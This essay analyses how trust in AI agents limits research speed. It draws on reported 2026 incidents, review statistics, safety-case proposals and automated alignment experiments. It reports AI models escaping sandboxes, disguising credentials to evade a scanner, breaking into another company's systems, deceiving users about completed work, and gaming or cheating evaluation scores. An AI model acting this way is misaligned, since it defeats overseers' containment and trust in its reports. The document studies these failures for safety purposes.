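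Most of these organizations have added AI review but kept human review. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. That human review may be shallow, though. When asked how well they understand the code, 58% said they follow the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

### Going ahead without checking

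A company can also decide that some faults take less work to fix than to prevent. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for review have to send their work to a human reviewer until their record improves.

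The software company Intercom automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. According to Clinton, Intercom reports that it now deploys twice as often and has 35% less downtime from faulty changes. This suggests that a company can skip human review of some changes without obvious harm. It does not show that skipping review made the product more reliable, because Intercom presumably chose its safest changes for automatic approval and may have improved other things at the same time.

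It is hard to choose what to leave unchecked. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention. Research may be even harder to sort by risk, because a small result can become important months later when someone builds on it.

Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend that experts check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. People who accept the other claims without checking them would then know roughly how often such claims are wrong. The audit works well for common faults but requires thousands of checks for rare ones, and an agent that can tell when people are looking may still pass.

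Using AI agents without checking their work takes no extra effort at first and can expand without limit, but the damage can grow with it. If a laboratory leaves 10,000 tasks a month unchecked and each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such event is about 10% in a month and 70% in a year. If the agents double their output, the laboratory reaches the same total risk in half the time.

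The replies to Davidson's post give two reasons why a company might run such a risk. It may know about the risk but fear falling behind a competitor, or it may not know because its systems have behaved well whenever anyone checked. In both cases research speeds up without better alignment, so the commenter's claim is wrong as a prediction of what companies will do, though they may still need better alignment to speed up safely.

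### How much of the speed gain needs better alignment

These methods, together with greater ability, could remove much of the checking on everyday work. In the previous section's example, greater ability alone made an agent safe enough to leave unchecked on tasks where a missed fault wastes 50 hours.

If a missed fault wastes 2,000 hours, the same agent would still game its measure of success eight times as often as people could accept without checking its work. AI reviewers would have to catch seven out of eight gamed results before people could stop checking. If each reviewer caught a third of them, six independent reviewers would be enough. But if nine reviewers together caught only as many as two independent ones, gamed results would still get through more than three times too often.

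The share of the gain available without better alignment therefore depends on how much work still needs a human check. Suppose a laboratory at first spends half an hour giving instructions for each eight-hour task and two hours reviewing the result, and that perfect alignment would let it stop reviewing. The table shows what share of the resulting gain in research speed it would get from the other routes. It leaves out the resources used by AI reviews and the damage from any faults that get through.

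| Work that still needs a human check | Gain if people can delegate 50% of research | Gain if they can delegate 80% | Gain if they can delegate all of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 76% | 69% | 44% |
| 50% | 45% | 36% | 17% |
| 80% | 17% | 12% | 5% |

People still approve about 81% of changes at Intercom, which puts it close to the bottom row. At the company He and colleagues studied, people still reviewed 68% of pull requests, which falls between the lower two rows. A laboratory with good tests could probably do better on routine code. If it can delegate about half of its research and has to check half of what it delegates, it would get a little under half of the gain even if alignment didn't improve. This is a rough guess, because nobody has measured how much of AI research can safely be covered by tests and AI reviewers.

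The commenter was writing about the last column, where AI does nearly all the research. Even a laboratory that had cut human review to a fifth would get less than half of the possible gain there, because the remaining reviews would take up almost half of its researchers' time. With 40-hour tasks, reviews would take up 16% of that time. A laboratory's speed depends more on the work it can't yet trust to tests or other AI systems as it gets closer to full automation.

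## What lost trust cost AI companies in 2026

If more trust speeds up research, a loss of trust should slow it down. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their best models because they were not confident enough that they could keep the models under control. These pauses are only a rough test of the argument, because the companies chose when to pause and published little about how the pauses affected them.

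### What OpenAI stopped

In the first case, OpenAI had designed a model to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model was instructed to post a result only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it, so that it could publish the result elsewhere. On another task, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company then suspended access to the model, but does not give the length of the suspension.

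Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a few of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. By July 20, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks without a serious evasion. OpenAI had made the first safeguards deliberately cautious and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

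In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped using its best models in its research clusters for any work that let them run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.

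OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on August 28, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

OpenAI had a second reason for caution in August. It could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had "critical" hacking abilities, so its safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

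On September 20, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet and query a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use on October 1.

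During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its training environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those environments to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and cut off internet access. Its models now train on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

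METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

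In late September, OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI did so because the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the September pause did not involve this model. The company hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, which would avoid repeating the earlier stages of training.

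### What Anthropic held back

The day after OpenAI announced its August pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. But on August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

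Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

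Before the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. With the delay, it was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### How much research time the pauses cost

Neither company has published how much research time it lost. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow the release of models. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, but that figure is little help in estimating the delay.

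OpenAI's two pauses, one of two weeks and one of 11 days, took up 25 of the 153 days from July through November. If reinforcement learning on its best models stopped completely both times, OpenAI lost roughly 16% of its training time in that period. The largest run lost more because it restarted later, while smaller runs that continued lost less.

Researchers also lost the help of the paused models. In the earlier example, a researcher who can delegate half of their work and reviews all of it works about 1.5 times as fast with agents as without them. Without any agents for 11 days, that researcher would lose slightly less than four days of their usual output. The September pause covered only OpenAI's most capable models, so researchers could probably reduce the loss by using weaker ones.

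Extra monitoring keeps using computing power after a pause ends. OpenAI estimated in August that its new system added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. With a fixed number of chips, those models could do about a sixth less work. If the overhead stays that high, it could eventually lead to more lost work than the pauses did.

There is also evidence that research slowed less than these estimates suggest. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The company's largest training run was on hold at the time, which may have freed chips for smaller experiments, and some of those may have tested the new safeguards. A count of experiments doesn't measure how much researchers learned from them.

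The pauses interrupted safety research as well. In August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, which implies that some of it had been waiting too. The September pause stopped evaluations along with training, and the cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic halted were a way to find dangerous abilities. But both companies also gave safety work people or computing power that might otherwise have gone to improving their models. The length of a pause therefore doesn't measure its effect on either kind of research.

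### What the companies no longer trusted

A model's escape from a sandbox shows faults in both the model and the sandbox. Some of the decisions also had reasons other than misbehavior.

| Case | Fault of alignment | Fault of containment | Other reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-horizon model | Deliberately evaded a security scanner | The sandbox had a hole | None known |
| OpenAI's August pauses | Agents broke into another company's systems | A software flaw let them out | Astra's hacking ability |
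| OpenAI's September pause | The model used a route to the internet that it shouldn't have | A configuration error left the route open | Earlier incidents had raised concern |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deceived users and exceeded its authority | None known | OpenAI thought users would be badly served |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | Alignment fell short of a new standard | Security fell short of a new standard | A stricter policy, with no incident behind it |

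GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of poor alignment delaying a product. The evidence from the Hugging Face attack and the September escape is more mixed, because in each case either good alignment or a secure sandbox would have kept the model contained.

OpenAI ended the September pause mainly by improving the sandbox, without first having to show that the models had become better aligned. OpenAI says it relies heavily on isolation during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. A company can therefore recover lost speed by trusting a model's environment more, even if it trusts the model no more than before.

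Isolation slows research in other ways. According to InfoCom, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler has argued that disconnecting AI data centers from the internet would effectively require moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. OpenAI's offline copies of the web are a less drastic solution. But an anonymous security engineer at the company described thousands of researchers building, changing and testing training environments that need many different tools and resources, which makes the environments hard to protect.

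Outside pressure probably mattered too, though no outsider seems to have forced any of the pauses. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development only after the September pause had begun, according to thezvi. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. That activity gives the company legal and reputational reasons to stop, whatever its researchers think of the models, though it also has commercial reasons to resume.

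Astra shows that trust can fall without a model behaving worse. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had often caught cheating, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials when its safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but still required its strictest security for work with Astra and monitored every internal use of the model with tools, because Astra could do much more damage if it misbehaved.

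People can safely check AI systems less only if alignment improves faster than the stakes rise. By the earlier rule, the value of a check depends on the fault rate multiplied by the damage from a missed fault. If a new model goes wrong a tenth as often but can do ten times the damage, people have just as much reason to check it as before.

### From lost trust to lost speed

The pauses show that a lack of trust can limit research. OpenAI stopped using models that could do useful work because it was not confident they would stay within their limits. But the trust it lost was mostly different from the kind that determines how much of an agent's work people review.

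OpenAI could not trust the long-horizon model to stay in its sandbox, even though its work was good enough to use. The model published, without permission, a better way to train a small language model, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cited that result. Reviewing its results more carefully would not have helped, because a review afterwards cannot undo a break-in.

A loss of trust can therefore slow research much more abruptly than you would expect from the output multiplier. Researchers who merely doubt an agent's results can review everything and still get an m of 3.2 on eight-hour tasks, but they get nothing from the agent if the company withdraws it. Gains in trust don't have a matching effect. Once a company is confident enough to run a model, further confidence in the model's conduct speeds up research only if it lets people cut back on work such as monitoring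 the model or approving its actions.

If OpenAI really lost 16% of its training time from July through November, alignment good enough to prevent both pauses would have given it about 20% more training time. That is much smaller than the nearly threefold gain in m from reviewing a fifth of eight-hour tasks instead of all of them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures training time and the other labor, but they suggest that preventing pauses would not be the main benefit of trust unless pauses became longer or more frequent.

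Even the 20% figure holds only if OpenAI would have lost nothing by continuing. If it had kept training in September without fixing its sandboxes, another escape might have forced a longer stop. A cancelled release can also delay research less than it delays the product. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, but its researchers could still study what had gone wrong and train another version.

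### Training runs that need a safety case

On September 28, OpenAI proposed that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them a "north star" because it does not yet know how to make them as rigorous for AI, where each new level of ability can bring unexpected behavior.

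Under the proposal, the people running a training run have to give good reasons to proceed. Without such a rule, it goes ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop it. A manager's confidence or an approaching deadline would not be enough, because they have to show that the trust is justified.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how this would work. The case has to cover three things:

- **Alignment training**, including whether the tasks reward cheating and whether the model changes its behavior when it recognizes a test.
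- **Containment**, including continual attempts to break out of the sandbox.
- **Monitoring**, with a deadline for responding to urgent alerts. If nobody acknowledges one in time, training pauses automatically.

Someone outside the team that wrote the case then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new vulnerability later undermines the case, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run.

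These rules give alignment a direct effect on training speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a run takes eight weeks, preparing its safety case takes one, and fixing a rejected case takes another four. If leaders reject half of all cases the first time, an average run takes 11 weeks. If better alignment cuts rejections to one in ten, the average falls to 9.4 weeks, and the laboratory can complete about 17% more runs in a year. A laboratory could get the same speedup by accepting weaker cases, so faster approvals alone would not show that its models had become more trustworthy.

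Thezvi welcomes the proposal but doubts that even full compliance would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. He would give more people a veto, including board members and technical staff. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. A blocked attempt is as much evidence of a model's intentions as a successful one. A company that left blocked attempts out of its safety case could conclude that a model was well aligned when the sandbox had prevented the harm.

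OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and by November it listed safety cases among the new processes that slow its releases. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside organizations whose first assessments will complement its safety cases, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training has rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether models have tried to do so, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

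Apollo studies how models behave when they might expect to get away with misbehaving, so its work could provide evidence that a clean record of reviewed tasks cannot. But OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge.

OpenAI has since suggested extending the same principle from single training runs to the overall ability of AI systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, propose shared limits on how far such systems may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing a limit, and the limits could change as confidence in safety and alignment methods grew.

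Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They therefore want the criteria for crossing the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Under these criteria, a company with an honest, well-behaved model could still have to wait until people could follow what it was doing.

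## Whether capabilities results are easier to check than safety results

A researcher can check whether an agent has made training code faster by timing it. It is harder to check an agent's argument that the next model is safe to release, and a manager may have to act on that argument before anything happens that could prove it wrong. If most capabilities research is like speeding up code and most safety research is like deciding on a release, more trustworthy agents will not help the two fields equally, though it isn't obvious which would gain more.

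### Three ways to judge research

Carlsmith sorts research into three classes by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, people ask whether a measurement improved, such as how well a language model predicts text from the internet. In "normal science", they also ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret the result and what to try next. They can disagree, but further experiments usually narrow the disagreement. Carlsmith puts mathematics in this class because people are good at checking proofs. In "conceptual research", people have to judge the work before anyone can test it, so they can only think about it and argue. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have made progress but still disagree widely.

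Highly abstract work can still count as normal science. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions. Work can also become normal science over time. Researchers once had little more than arguments about whether a model might deceive the people training it, but models are now capable enough for researchers to test some of those arguments by experiment.

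Both fields include work of all three kinds:

| How people judge the work | Capabilities research | Safety research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By a measurement | Making training code faster | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
| By experiments and their interpretation | Working out why a change to training helped | Testing whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
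| By argument alone | Planning how to build AI far more capable than today's | Identifying dangers that no current model can demonstrate |

Carlsmith, who is not a capabilities researcher, has the impression that capabilities work involves a good deal of normal science. He expects experimental safety research to be about as easy to check as physics or biology, and in some ways easier, because researchers can look inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. He worries most about conceptual safety research. Even a safety case based entirely on experiments is partly conceptual, because somebody has to judge what to conclude from the experiments.

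*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that capabilities researchers mostly aim at properties they can measure. They train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Safety researchers want to know whether a model would do serious harm once people relied on it, and they can't safely find out by trying. They have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and judge how much it reveals about how the model would act elsewhere. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". It argues that how quickly safety research can be automated matters, as well as whether it can be, because it has to keep up with capabilities research.

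### Two opposite predictions

Safety research seems to have more to gain from trust than capabilities research, as measured by the output multiplier m, the hours of skilled work obtained per hour of human time. Suppose two eight-hour tasks each need half an hour of instructions. The researcher might spend ten minutes reviewing the result of a capabilities task with a good automatic test, but two hours reviewing a safety task without one, as in the earlier example. If the researcher reviews a fifth of such tasks instead of all of them, m rises by 25% on the capabilities task, from 12 to 15, and nearly triples on the safety task, from 3.2 to 8.9.

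Carlsmith's distinction between checking a piece of work and checking the process that produced it supports the same conclusion. A manager who knows that an employee is honest only has to check the employee's code for innocent mistakes. Alignment research teaches people more about the process, and that knowledge is most useful when they can't judge the work itself.

However, people need evidence before they can justify checking less, and they gather it much faster where checking is easy. By the earlier rule, a researcher needs about 300 clean reviews to rule out a fault rate above 1%. Those reviews take 50 hours at ten minutes each, or 600 hours at two hours each. If each two-hour review catches only a fifth of serious faults, the researcher needs 1,500 of them, which is about a year and a half of one person's work. This suggests the opposite prediction, that capabilities research will speed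 up first and laboratories will delegate safety work last.

Both predictions can be true, since one is about the size of the gain and the other is about how soon it arrives. The outcome depends heavily on how much of capabilities research is normal science. Reviewing an agent's explanation of why a training method worked may take as long as reviewing a safety experiment. But if the explanation is wrong, the next training run will often go worse than expected and expose the mistake. Trust therefore brings a large gain in this kind of work, and people can find out fairly quickly whether the agent deserves it. If capabilities research includes a lot of this work, it could gain nearly as much from trust as safety research, and sooner.

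### Experiments in which researchers supplied the score

In Anthropic's test of training code, the average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. The test comes as close as any experiment to research whose only aim is to improve a number. Anthropic fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance. A clock measured the speedup, so people only had to trust that the correctness checks would catch a shortcut.

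Agents have also done well on safety problems that come with a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This mirrors the problem people would face in supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between teacher and student that a method recovers:

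(student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

The best possible result is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher got 60% of questions right and the best possible result was 80%, a score of 23% would mean that the student got about 65% right, and a score of 97% would mean about 79%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The researchers chose the problem, models, data and score, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress.

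The agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring, which let them tune their methods to the test. They also cheated. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. In the math version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

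The agents' best method, developed on chat data, recovered 94% of the gap in math and 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in math but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement could have been due to chance. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 97%. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they applied the tested method poorly.

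Understanding and verifying the agents' methods took Wen and colleagues far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the bottleneck in safety research to move to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without gaming them. Anthropic cautions that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* extended the approach to ten known faults. For each fault, the researchers picked three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on and kept another one hidden. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were given but never saw the test questions. Each attempt trained a small model for about half an hour, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in math, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults,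 the leading method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark.

These results depended on the choice of measures. When agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In about two thirds of those cases, agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. The researchers warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

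In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had optimized for that audit, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

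### An experiment in which experts judged the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had them write their own papers. The agents had no score to improve. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each run had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for chips.

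The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, judged the agents' success by reviewing their papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with little human help. But they had abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

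The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never redesigned the research. Since the authors rejected both papers, we can't tell whether the AI reviewer could recognize a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive initial claims when the evidence went against them. They ignored some explicit instructions, including a limit on the paper's length, but most of their failures came from poor judgment. The original authors would have learned very little about their questions from these papers even if they had believed every number, so a lack of trust was not what kept them from using the work.

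Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan more tests with newer models.

In these experiments, having a clear score mattered more to the agents' success than whether the problem was about safety. The agents succeeded on two safety problems with a score and failed on two open-ended questions, neither of which was a typical capabilities project. But the open-ended projects were also longer and required more originality, so the lack of a score may not be the only reason the agents failed. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much work at the leading AI companies is open-ended and how much aims to improve a known measure. If most of the work has a clear measure, companies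 could automate capabilities research with agents that still write poor papers.

### How honest agents can produce a misleading safety assessment

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that a plan many people in the field favor could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system by mistake. Under this plan, today's agents help researchers assess whether the next generation of agents is *scheming*, which means strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the assessment finds that this is unlikely enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. The paper argues that the mistake could happen even if the first agents are not scheming and nobody sabotages the research.

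The trouble comes from what the paper calls *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly. Deciding what an honesty test on a small model implies about a much more capable one is harder, and experts may all make the same mistake.

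An assessment can go wrong because a single study contains an error nobody notices. The paper gives the example of an agent that stores a test in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model being tested might see the name, realize it is a test and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors over several months, and reviewers catch 80 of them. The developer then trains the agent on the reviewers' feedback, which removes nine tenths of the errors they can recognize and none of the others. Over the next few months, the agent makes 28 errors, and the reviewers catch eight. The agent has improved, but the reviewers now catch only 29% of its errors. If they still believe they catch 80%, they will think they have missed two errors when they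 have missed 20.

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which ten studies each suggest that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models work. As an illustration, suppose people first put the chance of scheming at 20%, and each study's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the ten studies are independent, the chance falls to about one in 4,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a scheming model would then pass the tests as easily as any other, the chance of scheming is about one in 40. That is a hundred times higher, and another thousand studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

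Human researchers share assumptions too. The paper predicts that the problem will be worse with agents because copies of one model share the same training and agents can produce far more studies than anyone can compare. It also predicts that some future safety arguments will be too difficult for people to follow.

Most sciences eventually correct such mistakes. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's work persuaded them otherwise. The paper argues that safety researchers can't rely on this process, because they may not discover that an assessment was too optimistic until after the developer has deployed a misaligned system.

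This case rests mainly on reasoning, since errors that nobody notices are hard to count. The paper does cite some evidence from impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. This shows that models can produce misleading work when a task is too hard. But people caught these failures, so the figures don't measure how many errors escape review in real research.

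### Why safety agents may seem more reliable than they are

Reviewers who miss most of the errors in safety work may come to trust it sooner than capabilities work. Suppose agents make serious errors in 5% of tasks in both fields, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in capabilities work but 10% of those in safety work. They would find errors in 4% of capabilities tasks and 0.5% of safety tasks. A laboratory that judged its agents by these records would think them eight times as reliable on safety, and it might cut its review of safety work first.

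This trust would be misplaced, but it would speed up safety research. The laboratory would finish more studies and cite more evidence in its safety assessments. It couldn't detect the problem from its records, because fewer reviews would also find fewer errors. Capabilities research is partly protected from this, since a training method that doesn't work will usually produce a worse model than expected, no matter who reviewed it.

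A laboratory can measure how good its reviewers are by planting errors and counting how many they find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. If the second team found only ten of 100 planted errors, the laboratory would know that passing review is weak evidence that a paper is free of errors. But planted errors may be easier to find than the ones an agent makes unknowingly, so a high detection rate would be less informative than a low one.

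### Whether companies will have to solve the problem anyway

Carlsmith offered a more hopeful view in April 2025, a year before the institute's paper. He argues that capabilities researchers also have trouble judging AI work. Models game coding tasks, which are central to capabilities research. A developer who asks an AI system for a plan to build more capable AI might also get one that fails because the system went along with the developer's mistaken ideas. Such problems would slow capabilities research as well, so companies would have strong commercial reasons to solve them. Companies that want AI to design products or find cures for cancer also need ways to judge work that has no simple score. Safety researchers could then use the methods they develop.

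Carlsmith doesn't find this fully reassuring. A capabilities team can usually try again after a failed training run, but a team that relies on a flawed safety case may not get a second attempt. The solutions could also come too late. Companies might automate capabilities research long before they automate sciences such as biology. Or they might train models on tasks with clear scores until the models' general ability carries over to vaguer tasks. This could require much more powerful systems, which are more likely to scheme. In a comment on the essay, Carlsmith writes that, leaving scheming aside, people should expect safety research to be about as hard to automate as other sophisticated work unless they have a particular reason to think otherwise. He thinks there are reasons to expect it to be harder, because some of the difficulties in judging safety research would probably remain even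 if AI developers used quite different methods.

Commercial pressure will also probably fix only the errors that companies notice. A company learns that its product plan was bad when customers don't buy the product, but it gets no similar signal that a safety argument is flawed until something goes wrong. Companies' methods for judging business plans may therefore work partly because the market eventually corrects them, and the market would not correct those methods when they are applied to safety.

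Carlsmith also proposes automating experimental safety research first and using it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach the right answers with the model's help. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems that people can't check.

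The institute's researchers consider such methods the best candidates, but say that success on problems people can check does not prove success on those they can't, unless somebody understands why the ability carries over. Methods that break a hard question into easier ones also have trouble when the answers depend on shared assumptions, as in the ten studies. The paper suggests having agents condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies that people would have time to check carefully.

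Anthropic's agents have worked on using weak models to train strong ones. Anthropic hopes that if this can be done reliably, people might be able to train agents to judge research that is too vague to score. But the agents' method would first have to work on the kind of model that Anthropic sells, and the only trial so far showed no clear improvement.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* takes a narrower approach, using agents where benchmarks chosen in advance determine what works. It acknowledges that agents could be dangerous on tasks where human judgment is flawed. This approach can't help with faults nobody has thought to measure, and it would be slower for faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days. A hundred half-hour attempts, one after another, take about two days, while a hundred three-day attempts take most of a year. The paper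 therefore suggests that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. But this delay affects both fields, because capabilities researchers who want agents to complete week-long projects also have to wait for the agents to finish.

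## How compute, staff and incentives divide the gain

Even if a company gave safety and capabilities researchers the same agents, and trusted the agents equally in both fields, the two fields might not speed up equally. Agents supply labor, and more labor does little for researchers who spend most of their time waiting for chips. A team also gains nothing from a trustworthy agent if the company uses it for someone else's work.

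### Labor and computing power

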